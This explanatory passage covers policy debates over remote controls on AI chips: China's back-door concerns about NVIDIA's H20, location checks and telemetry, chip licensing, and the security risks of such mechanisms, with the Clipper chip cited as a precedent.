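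China objects to possible back doors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a device or read its data. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20. NVIDIA denies that it can disable its chips remotely. Vietnam Star quotes the company as saying of its tracking software, "There is no kill switch."

A simple location check needs only the chip's signature and the timing of its reply, so it doesn't need access to the owner's data. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily the chips are used, which a rival government might consider sensitive. NVIDIA publishes the program's source code so that customers can see what it sends, and says the program cannot change the server's settings. Neither the published code nor this claim would reassure a government that feared a hidden function in the chip itself.

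Licensing is harder to defend against this objection, because its purpose is to let the issuer stop the chip. A country that relied on licensed chips for its hospitals or banks would give the issuer power over them, even if the issuer never read any data. Offline licences reduce that power somewhat, since the owner knows in advance how much work each one allows and can store several. But a large store of licences would let the owner keep training long after breaking an agreement.

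Security researchers worry that criminals and spies could also exploit any mechanism built for official use. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency encryption device that had a built-in way for officials to read private messages and serious security flaws. CNAS argues that chip controls don't need this kind of access, and recommends paying outside experts to look for weaknesses before governments rely on the controls. Even with good design, a stolen signing key could let an attacker issue licences for smuggled chips, and a flaw in the licence check could shut down thousands of legitimate chips at once.
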